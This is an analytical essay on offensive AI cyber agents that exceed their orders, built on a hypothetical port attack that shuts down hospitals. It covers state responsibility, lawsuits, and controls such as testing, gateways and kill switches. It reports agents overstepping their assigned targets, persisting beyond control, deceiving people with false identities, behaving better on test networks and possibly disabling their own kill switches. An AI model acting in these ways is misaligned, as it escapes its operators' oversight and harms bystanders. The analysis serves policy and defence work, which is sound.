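Ee and colleagues also warn that agents that are hard to shut down may appear soon after the first agents that can sustain themselves. They write that a rogue population could outgrow efforts to contain it if agents became able to keep learning after release, or if a weak or hostile government protected the computers they run on in return for money or intelligence. They consider government protection highly speculative, since the agent would need to be very skilled at negotiating and few governments would trust it.

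State A might provide that shelter itself. If the escaped agent were still doing more damage to State B than to anyone else, State A could decide not to use a kill switch that still worked. That would not be loss of control, but the hospitals in State C could not tell whether State A was unable to stop the agent or unwilling to.

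## Attribution, escalation and legal responsibility

An agent that survives only briefly can still cause trouble between governments. In the port scenario, the agent shuts down the supplier's scheduling software, and within hours hospitals in State C are turning patients away. State C's government has to decide who did this, and whether they meant to, before anyone can prove either.

### Why State C may see a deliberate attack

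State C's investigators would find stolen passwords, disguised traffic and a shutdown command. This evidence would point to a deliberate attack, and in a sense the attack was deliberate, because the agent broke into the supplier on purpose. The investigators could not learn from the supplier's logs that the cyber command had asked for something else.

Suppose State C's analysts initially think that State A is twice as likely to have attacked the hospitals deliberately as to have lost track of its own operation. A skilful break-in is about equally likely in both cases, so finding one leaves the odds at two to one. But if signs that the attacker had tried the port first were four times as likely after an overrun as after a deliberate attack, finding them would change the odds to two to one in favour of an overrun. That evidence is on State B's network, however, and State B may not share it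 if it is happy for State C to believe that State A attacks hospitals deliberately.

State A has several reasons to stay silent. To explain the outage, it would have to admit to the attack on the port and reveal the flaws and methods its cyber command uses. It could also face claims for compensation. State A may not know what happened if its agent reported only that the port's software was down.

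OpenAI had no secret operation to protect, but the FBI already knew about the Hugging Face break-in by the time OpenAI connected its agents to it, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that commercial AI tools refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion. The company instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done.

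The supplier in the port scenario would need the same records to find out which passwords the agent had stolen and what it had left behind. If engineers only restored the software from a backup, the agent might shut it down again, since its orders are to keep it down for 72 hours. An anonymous warning from State A with the technical details might shorten the outage, but the supplier would have good reason to distrust it, and details that only the attacker could know would point to State A.

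### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which players responded to a cyberattack of unknown origin. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Each run had between 11 and 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

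In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide, and that their motive is unknown.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they believed responsible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for military moves to forestall China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They might want a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue agent. These responses conflict, since a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive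 responses.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Many players doubted that the government could shut down selected machines without shutting everything down, and they wanted faster analysis of AI models and backup systems for services such as health care. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and a pre-arranged private channel to China for dealing with rogue agents.

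Exercises like this are useful for revealing what information and equipment decision-makers would lack, but they can't show how likely such an attack is or what a real government would do. RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked the players to deal with that uncertainty, so it is not surprising that attribution dominated the discussion. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the four runs are not exact repeats.

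The players mostly considered attacks by a hostile state, terrorists or a rogue agent. State C faces a combination of state action and a rogue agent, because State A launched the agent but the agent attacked the hospitals against State A's orders. If State C treats State A purely as an enemy, it may lose the help of the only party that knows how the agent works.

### How an intrusion could reach nuclear forces

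States have so far kept cyber conflict limited, and no government treated the NotPetya attack as grounds for war. Military retaliation would usually harm the retaliating state far more than the cyberattack did. Governments have also had time to talk before deciding how to respond. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a crisis link between them to cover cyber incidents, though the Kremlin said in 2024 that the link was not in use.

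An intrusion into military networks could lead to a nuclear crisis because nuclear forces rely partly on satellites, communications and software that conventional forces also use. Suppose State B has nuclear weapons, and its navy gets supplies through the port. While looking for another way in, the agent enters a naval logistics network that shares communication links with State B's early-warning system. State B's defenders find the intruder but can't tell whether its purpose is to get the berth schedules or to disable early warning before a nuclear strike. If State B's leaders fear a strike, they may feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

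Much depends on how long State B's leaders have to decide. If they found the intruder in a quiet month, they would have days to investigate, but during a military crisis they might have minutes. A Russian land-based missile, for example, takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and in that time American leaders would have to detect it, judge its purpose and choose a response.

Nuclear systems have had security weaknesses. In the 1990s, a faulty firewall could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. US commanders have since described the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems as fairly minimal, because much of the equipment is old and has few connections to other networks. Modernisation is likely to add more of these connections.

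AI agents could increase the danger by making operations against military systems more frequent and less predictable. But for a crisis to occur, an agent would have to enter a shared network and the defenders would have to discover it when they already feared an attack. There is no sound basis for estimating how likely this is. The risk is greater when a state has poor intelligence about its rivals' nuclear systems, because its cyber command can't put a network off limits if it doesn't know what the network is connected to.

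### When an agent's acts count as the state's

To hold State A legally responsible, State C must show that the conduct counts as State A's and that it broke an obligation State A owed to State C. The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Courts and governments accept most of the Articles as existing law, although they are not a treaty.

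Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's own bodies, including its cyber command, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, conclude that this holds whether a human or a machine carried out the act.

Article 7 largely rules out the defence that State A never authorised the attack on the supplier, because official conduct counts as the state's even when it exceeds or contradicts orders. The drafters were thinking of soldiers and officials, not AI agents. But calling the agent a mere tool would not help State A, since the cyber command chose to use it.

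Contractors complicate matters, as the table shows.

| Who runs the agent | When the conduct counts as State A's | If the agent exceeds its orders |
|---|---|---|
| The cyber command | When it acts officially (Article 4) | It still counts (Article 7) |
| A contractor with government powers under State A's law | When it uses those powers (Article 5) | It still counts (Article 7) |
| Any other contractor or proxy | When it acts on State A's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8) | It depends on how closely the act was tied to the mission and how much control State A had |

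The test for control is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped select their targets. But the court held that the United States was not legally responsible for the rebels' violations because it had lacked effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

Hiring a contractor lets State A argue that the conduct was not its own, which it could not argue if it used its own staff. The argument is weak in the port case, because the contractor's agent attacked the supplier to carry out State A's instructions. It would be stronger if State A had only given a hacker group an agent that does not refuse requests and let the group choose how to use it.

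### Whether an unforeseen act breaks a rule

The Articles contain no general requirement of intent. Whether an accident can break a rule therefore depends on the rule.

The ban on intervening in another state's affairs is hard to apply to the hospital outage, because a breach requires coercion and State A was not trying to make State C do anything. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force might apply if patients died, but an outage that only postponed operations would probably not count as a use of force.

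A claim that State A violated State C's sovereignty is more promising, and it is the simplest one State C could make. Many governments hold that a state's cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty if it disables equipment there, and State C might not have to prove intent. But governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and Britain does not accept that it is.

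State C could also argue that the decision to deploy the agent was itself a breach. States have a duty to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states. In the classic case, Corfu Channel (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that it must have known about. Governments increasingly accept that a similar duty applies to cyber operations, though some deny that it is binding.

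State A could breach this duty without having foreseen the exact route from the port to the hospitals. State C could argue that State A should have expected an agent with weakened safeguards to attack somebody else's systems. This argument became harder to dispute after OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that their agents had done so. State A also failed to look up the supplier's customers, which would have been an easy precaution.

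State A might call the agent's behaviour an unforeseen event beyond its control. The Articles excuse a state if such an event makes it impossible to meet an obligation, unless the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had accepted the risk. A state that removed the safeguards itself would find it hard to use this excuse.

State C would do best to make both arguments, because each has a weakness. To prove that the decision to deploy was careless, State C needs to know how State A tested the agent and what the results were, and State A controls that evidence. A sovereignty claim depends mostly on evidence of what happened in State C, but some governments would reject the claim outright.

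### If the two states are at war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies if State A and State B are at war, but generally not to peacetime espionage or covert action. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, which can include a port that ships arms to the front but not one that handles only civilian goods. When the agent switches to the supplier, it makes a targeting decision that nobody in the cyber command has made.

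The same rules prohibit weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. If an AI agent is likely enough to go beyond its assigned target, using it might be unlawful even when that target is legitimate.

It is unclear whether all of these rules would apply to scheduling software. Nayak and colleagues note that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a leading study of how international law applies to cyber operations, disagreed about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as an "attack". Hospitals have special protection that does not depend only on whether an operation counts as an attack.

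The proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected before the attack. That assessment should include a 2% chance of shutting down 50 hospitals, even if the attack would most likely shut down none. There is no agreed method for weighing a small chance of great harm against a probable military gain.

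State A can't simply plead ignorance, because it has a duty to take precautions. Commanders must do what is feasible to check their targets and reduce civilian harm. They must also call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or the civilian harm would be excessive. State A can't call off an attack if its agent no longer responds to stop orders, so it should make sure beforehand that it can stop the agent.

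Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons. Nayak and colleagues say no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon, although reviews are often secret. Agents are hard to review because they are easy to change. If a lawyer approves a model in March and the cyber command fine-tunes it in April, the review may no longer describe the weapon State A uses.

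### Whether autonomy leaves a gap in the law

Nayak and colleagues accept that existing law is sufficient to attribute an agent's actions to the state that deploys it, but they still see an accountability vacuum. In eleven operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states, including NotPetya and the Viasat attack, they found almost no legal consequences or compensation. On another view, existing law is sufficient because the state remains responsible for any agent it deploys.

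They also propose a score from 0 to 1 for a state's control over a cyber weapon. It is a weighted average of how well the state understands the weapon (25%), can predict its actions (25%), can stop it (30%), has time to intervene (10%) and can check afterwards what it did (10%). The minimum acceptable score depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian:

minimum score = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

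R, the required ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, is set at 15. For a purely civilian target, π is 1 and the minimum score is 0.98. The eleven operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and even a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights and the value of R themselves, so the exact scores matter little. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A weapon that scored 0.60 for stopping and full marks for everything else would get 0.88 overall and pass when π was 0.85. The researchers therefore say that each measure also needs its own check.

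A more basic problem with using the eleven operations as evidence of a gap is that none is known to have relied on a modern AI agent, so AI can't explain why nobody paid. Governments were failing to enforce the existing rules long before they had such agents.

The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose could even weaken State C's legal position. It makes a state responsible for harm that an autonomous system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", and a scope violation is by definition outside those parameters. State C would be better off relying on Article 7, which already covers official conduct that exceeds orders.

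*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) identifies a different gap, concerning civilians who launch AI agents. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one causal step or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes it.

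A civilian who lays a mine meets the first test, because the mine later carries out a decision the civilian has already made. A hacker who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to run does not, because the hacker has not decided which machines it will attack or how. The hacker also fails the second test, because no other person takes part in the operation. The guidance would therefore treat the hacker like someone who designs weapons. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the guidance's purpose.

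This could matter if a contractor's civilian staff launched State A's agent and State B wanted to know whether it could lawfully attack them. Saito and colleagues rank orders on five levels, from a fully specified attack to an objective alone. The port order is probably at the third level, because it names the target system but leaves the method to the agent. Saito and colleagues consider cases at that level debatable but manageable. Their framework no longer works at the fifth level, where an order gives only an objective, such as "reduce State B's trade".

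Saito and colleagues reject the objection that launching an agent at a chosen target is itself the decisive act, as launching a missile is. They argue that an agent makes new decisions after launch, while a mine or a worm follows rules that a person has already set. If they are right, the status of the person who launched the agent is unclear, but this does not affect State A's own responsibility.

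Autonomy makes it harder to hold individuals responsible. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, and the officer who ordered the attack on the port did not intend to harm any hospitals. State A could therefore owe compensation even if no one in its cyber command had committed a crime.

### Suing a state and suing a company

The hospitals would have little chance of recovering their losses from State A in court. States are usually immune from lawsuits in one another's courts, and the exceptions are narrow. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case against Ethiopia over spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad. In 2022 the High Court in London let a spyware case against Saudi Arabia proceed, so the outcome can depend on where the victim sues.

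State C could bring a claim on the hospitals' behalf, but the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Even if State C won, it might not be paid quickly. The court ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s. State C could instead take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make State A comply. But State C would itself be breaking the law if it took them against the wrong state.

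A company is much easier to sue than a state. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. State C would make a similar argument about the decision to deploy an agent. But California could also subpoena information from OpenAI, which State C could not do to a foreign cyber command.

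According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that the company's testing was a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

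According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations and held both named defendants liable, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

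A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the lawsuit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. OpenAI says the lawsuit is completely without merit.

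Hugging Face, the direct victim, brought neither lawsuit. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that the company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight. Delangue instead asked OpenAI to contribute $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence. A small hospital might be even less willing to sue and have less to offer a company in a negotiation.

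If a contractor ran State A's agent, the hospitals might be able to sue the contractor. The messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, and in 2021 an American appeals court denied NSO state immunity. A jury later awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in damages, which the judge cut to about $4 million. WhatsApp had discovered the intrusions on its own systems and traced them to NSO, whereas the hospitals would first have to find out that the contractor existed.

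## Rules for building, buying and using offensive AI tools

Even if State C won its case, the hospitals would get their money years after the outage. Rules that apply while State A is building, approving or running its agent could prevent the outage. State A's own government would have to make most of these rules, because AI laws often exempt military and intelligence work.

*When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Europe paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption includes modified systems and applies whether a government body or a company runs them. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties under the Act, but a cyber command that removes the model's refusals and uses it to attack a port has none. The Council of Europe's AI treaty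 also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

Csernatoni and Pawlak think EU law has a gap even where it applies, because it mostly checks products before sale, while an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings and changes as it gains new tools. They want monitoring during use, limits on what agents may do, logs, incident reports and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. A cyber command would need the same safeguards, but the Act gives nobody the power to impose them on it.

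In the United States, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill lists loss of control among the incidents the Department of Energy may need to evaluate (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system operating beyond its intended scope, so the hospital outage would count even if State A recalled the agent within an hour. But evaluating a developer's model would reveal little about a version that a cyber command later altered.

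### The American programme for private cyber operators

In August 2026 the White House published *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a presidential memorandum that lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, review each operation and must approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop and notify the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme.

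WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the White House programme for private-sector cyber operations as closer to supervised government contracting than to companies hacking back on their own. According to Lawfare, it appears to rely on an exemption in the American anti-hacking law. It gives companies no new legal protections, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*.

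State A's attack on the port would not qualify, because the port is not a criminal group. But the programme could bring companies into conflict with foreign states. Under the memorandum, officials assume that a criminal group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence connects them. A company might therefore attack a group that works closely with State B's intelligence service, and State B might see this as an American attack on itself.

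The memorandum does not mention AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents, and proposes eight guardrails in case companies use them. The table compares these guardrails with the memorandum's public text.

| Proposed guardrail for AI operations | Closest rule in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Tests of each AI system on realistic, secure copies of networks | Standards for the company's skill and record, none for its tools |
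| Certification of each system by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress | Written approval of each operation by two directors |
| Real-time monitoring | General government oversight and control |
| Built-in means to restrain or shut down the system | A duty to stop, with no technical requirement |
| Detailed, tamper-proof logs | Reports on the company's activities |
| A narrower set of targets | Any foreign cybercrime group that harms American interests and has no clear state control |
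| Stronger penalties | A bond of at least $1 million, if the departments require one |
| Stricter reporting of overruns, including to Congress | Notice to the Center, which tells the Justice Department |

A classified annex and later operating procedures may fill some of these gaps. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the programme works. In mid-October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still appointing leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

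### Before use

A cyber command can catch harmful changes in a model's behaviour before an operation, but only if it tests the version it will use. State A would need to retest the model after each round of fine-tuning and each change to the harness. The tests should use the wording of real orders, since some misalignment appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

A short run of clean tests proves little. An agent that oversteps in 1% of operations has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without doing so. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, testers need n tests without a violation, where

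(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean tests. In the earlier example, State A would insist on a rate below 0.5% if it had to bear all the harm, and showing that would take about 600 clean tests. The result would apply only to networks like those in the tests.

Testers therefore need a cyber range, a set of machines that imitates real networks. In the port case, the range should include a supplier with other customers, so that testers can see whether the agent goes through that supplier. It should also have active defences. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite British tests in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled against a hardened, defended network. An agent is most likely to overstep when it is blocked, and testers would rarely see this on an undefended range. The range must have no route to the internet, or the tests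 could harm outsiders, as several did in 2026.

A procurement office could enforce these rules by refusing to buy any tool without test results. However, the cyber command would usually run the tests itself and may be in a hurry. The AI agent may also detect that it is on a test network and behave better there than on a real one.

Securing the weights would keep others from using the model, but it would not stop State A's own agent from overstepping. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone with only the weights of a military cyber agent could rebuild the rest of the system. State A should therefore guard the altered weights like a weapon, on isolated machines that few people can use. Security inspectors could check these safeguards, but an insider might still copy the weights. The protection also ends if State A sends a full copy of the model onto a victim's network.

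### At authorisation

Requiring approval from a minister or another senior official affects the decision to delegate, because a minister is more likely than a cyber commander to consider how a mistake would harm the country. Seeking approval is also a chance to consult the ministries that would have to deal with the consequences. The American procedures, for example, must include coordination with the State and Treasury departments. Legislators could enforce the rule by demanding to see the signed approvals, even if only in secret.

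Agents weaken this rule by making it possible to run many more operations. If a command went from 20 operations a year to 500, an official would have to decide on about two every working day and might start approving them without much thought. The White House memorandum directs the Center to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. Software might then screen proposals before the directors see them, and the directors might come to rely on its results.

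A written risk assessment could prevent harm more directly. Before the attack on the port, someone would have had to list the organisations that share its software, suppliers or networks, and describe what would happen to each if the agent reached it. State A would probably then have seen that the hospitals were at risk. If nobody could identify the supplier's customers, that should count against the operation. Csernatoni and Pawlak also recommend political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk uses. The assessment is of little use if its author knows that the commander has already decided, so someone outside the command should review it.

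Narrow target lists help prevent scope violations by making clear what counts as one. An order to disable scheduling software on six named machines leaves the agent less room for interpretation than an order to stop cargo. The American programme limits operations to a type of group, which is much less precise because criminals rent ordinary servers and hijack other people's. Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that companies could hit non-American firms by mistake if officials don't review proposals strictly.

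### During use

An agent can reinterpret a target list in its instructions, so the operator should also enforce the list outside the model. A gateway on State A's network could block connections to any address not on the list, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Inspectors could test the gateway without understanding the model. But the gateway could not stop the agent from going on from the port to the supplier, because only the traffic to the port would pass through it.

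State A could therefore also require a person to approve any destructive step. Preparing the attack might take days, so one check before the shutdown would add little delay. The person would need evidence about the machine from a source other than the agent, because the agent might wrongly describe the supplier's server as the port's. Even this check would fail if the agent stole a password that let it shut the software down without approval.

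An expiry date would limit how long the agent could persist. Stuxnet had one that worked without contact with its operators. But an agent might remove the date, and it could harm the hospitals long before then. Expiry also wouldn't reverse the damage, so if the agent had deleted a database, the schedules would still be missing after 72 hours. A better rule would also require State A to use methods whose effects the victim can easily reverse, and to confirm this before the attack.

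Logs help the operator notice a problem and help victims recover from it. State A should store them where the agent can't change them, which is difficult when the agent works without a connection. A state may also prefer not to have a detailed record of an illegal operation. A legislature could require one but would have trouble checking whether the command had complied.

Whoever monitors the agent must know which signs to look for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, propose seven indicators of a loss of control:

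- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that only seemed right during training
- gradual drift in behaviour

They also define warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 means there are no indicators anywhere. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 covers consistent incidents across different real uses, or two indicators in the same system. The description of level 4 includes three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Level 5 means control has broken down and there is large-scale harm.

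The paper, published in February 2026, took no position on the current level. The incidents of that summer are hard to place on the scale because they began in tests, which suggests level 1, but affected real organisations. In the UK test, the agent that used false identities against a software maintainer combined deception, manipulation and concealment.

The indicators are even harder to apply to an offensive agent, because its orders require some of the same behaviour. State A wants its agent to deceive the port's defenders, steal passwords and avoid removal. To be useful, a monitor would have to compare each action with the orders and raise an alarm only when the agent went beyond them, for example by stealing a password from the supplier rather than the port. Hiding activity from State B would be normal, but hiding it from State A would be a reason to end the operation.

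### Kill switches and the need to stay hidden

State A may want to stop the agent before its expiry date, for example when the first hospital loses its schedules. To do that, it needs a kill switch whose signal can reach the agent. But messages can reveal a hidden agent, and an agent on an isolated network may have no outside connection. State A also needs a switch that, unlike WannaCry's, its enemy can't trigger.

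If the agent keeps working until it receives a stop command, State A cannot stop it after losing contact. State A could instead renew the agent's permission at regular intervals, with the agent stopping whenever a renewal fails to arrive. This is much safer for third parties because a lost connection ends the operation. But State A may dislike this design because State B could end the attack by blocking the signal.

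Frequent renewals also make the agent easier to find. Suppose each permission lasts T hours in a 72-hour operation, and defenders have an independent 3% chance of noticing each renewal. The agent needs 72/T − 1 renewals, so the chance that defenders notice at least one is

1 − 0.97^(72/T − 1)

| Length of each permission | Renewals needed | Chance of discovery through renewals | Longest wait for the agent to stop |
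|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11 | 28% | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 5 | 14% | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 2 | 6% | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 0 | 0% | 72 hours |

The 3% figure is only illustrative, but the example shows how secrecy can conflict with the hospitals' safety. The hospitals would be safest with the shortest permission, while a commander who cared only about secrecy would choose the longest. A state that bears little of the harm has a reason to prefer the commander's choice, so someone outside the command should set the maximum length.

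The agent may also interfere with the switch, since an agent good at disabling security software could disable the program that checks for renewals. Designers could put the check in a separate, simpler program that has more privileges than the agent and takes no instructions from it. They could also train a hidden stop signal into the model, but they would have to keep the signal secret from the agent and deliver it without revealing who sent it. These ideas are largely untested, and an agent running on someone else's machine may eventually get around any of them.

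The most dependable rule is that the model must stay on State A's own machines, which would prevent most persistence. Under this rule, State A could not send a full agent into an isolated network and would have to use fixed code there instead. It would lose some possible targets, but its most capable agents would not fit on most victims' computers anyway.

### After an overrun

Even after the software goes down, a prompt warning can shorten the outage. The American memorandum gives three examples of an operation exceeding its limits. In all three, the unintended target is a US person, a system in the United States or a system that a US person controls. The duty to stop is broader than these examples, so it should also apply if a company's agent reached a hospital in State C. But the public text does not require anyone to warn the hospital. Just Security would require reports to congressional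 committees and as much public disclosure as possible, but the hospital might still have to wait for the information it needs.

A stronger rule would give the operator a deadline, such as 24 hours, to tell victims which machines the agent had entered and which passwords it had taken. A national cyber emergency team could pass this on and vouch for it without naming the source, which would make the warning easier to trust than an anonymous message. State A's legislature could punish officials who stayed silent, but only if it found out, and State C could not enforce the rule.

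Incident reports would also help other operators avoid the same mistakes. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for shared channels for reporting strange agent behaviour and a common way to classify failures. A cyber command would probably share such reports only with close allies, and might remove the details that made them useful.

Contractors also need a financial reason to be careful. The $1 million minimum bond is 0.01% of the $10 billion in damage that the White House estimated NotPetya caused. A lawsuit could cost a company far more than the bond, since Mondaq's *License To Hack* finds nothing in the memorandum that protects contractors from civil claims for collateral damage. But the government might later promise to cover such costs, which would give contractors less reason to take precautions.

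Making contractors liable for everything their agents do, intended or not, would help victims more than a larger bond. The hospitals would not have to prove that the contractor had tested its agent carelessly. Contractors would probably need insurance, and insurers would have their own reasons to check the gateway and the kill switch. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy does not go this far, because victims must still prove the rest of their case.

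### Limits set by suppliers and exporters

A supplier can refuse to let a state use its model for certain purposes or without certain safeguards. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe one such refusal, by Anthropic in February 2026. The US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The defence department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI received a military contract within hours.

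Anthropic's two conditions would not have protected the port, because shutting down scheduling software is neither lethal targeting nor surveillance. By June, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive work or considering it. A supplier's refusal also achieves little if its competitors accept the work. Just Security reported that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, that would let it use their models on classified systems.

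A supplier could insist on hosting the model on its own servers and keeping the right to cut off access. That would be easier to enforce than a customer's promise about how it will use the model. But a cyber command has good reasons not to let a company watch a secret attack, and a government can threaten a supplier that insists on these terms.

Suppliers and governments can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries. In early July, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, this disabled both models for every customer.

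Controls like these can keep a foreign state from renting the best American models. They don't restrain the United States itself, or a state that uses an open-weight model or stolen weights. They can also take useful tools away from defenders abroad. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Europe can't rely on safeguards or access that Washington may change, and needs controls of its own.

### Ban, non-proliferation, restraint or defence

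Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban on autonomous cyber weapons would work, although it would in principle remove the danger at its source. Offensive cyber tools are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and they are especially valuable to small states. Inspectors could hardly verify a ban, because a state that showed them its tools would reveal the software flaws those tools depend on, and others would fix those flaws. Code is also much easier to copy than nuclear material. They also argue that a ban might make defenders complacent, but this objection is weaker, because armies still prepare for chemical attacks even though a treaty bans chemical weapons.

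States could instead agree on what they will not attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest ruling out attacks on hospitals, civilian critical infrastructure and nuclear command systems. Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than a ban on tools, since victims usually notice when their systems fail. But the voluntary norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that UN members endorsed in 2015 did not prevent NotPetya two years later. A rule limited to intentional attacks would also not cover the hospital outage. A better agreement would forbid states from launching any agent they can't reliably keep away from protected systems, and require them to warn one another if an agent escapes.

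Non-proliferation aims to limit how many actors have such agents. Dubber and Lazar urge states not to leak offensive tools or give them to proxies, who may lack the discipline to control them. They also want researchers to consider the risks before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks. These measures would reduce the number of operators but would not stop a state that can build its own agent. Capable open-weight models make the measures less effective, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

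Restraint in use covers the approvals, target limits and kill switches described above. These measures directly address the scope violation that harms the hospitals, and a state can adopt them without waiting for a treaty. Their weakness is that the state checks its own compliance, usually in secret.

Stronger defences would protect victims even if State A ignored every rule. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls and offline records. The supplier could separate the port's system from the hospitals' systems so that an attack on one did not disable the others. Hospitals could print the next three days' schedules every evening so they could keep treating many patients through a 72-hour outage. These measures also protect against criminals and ordinary faults.

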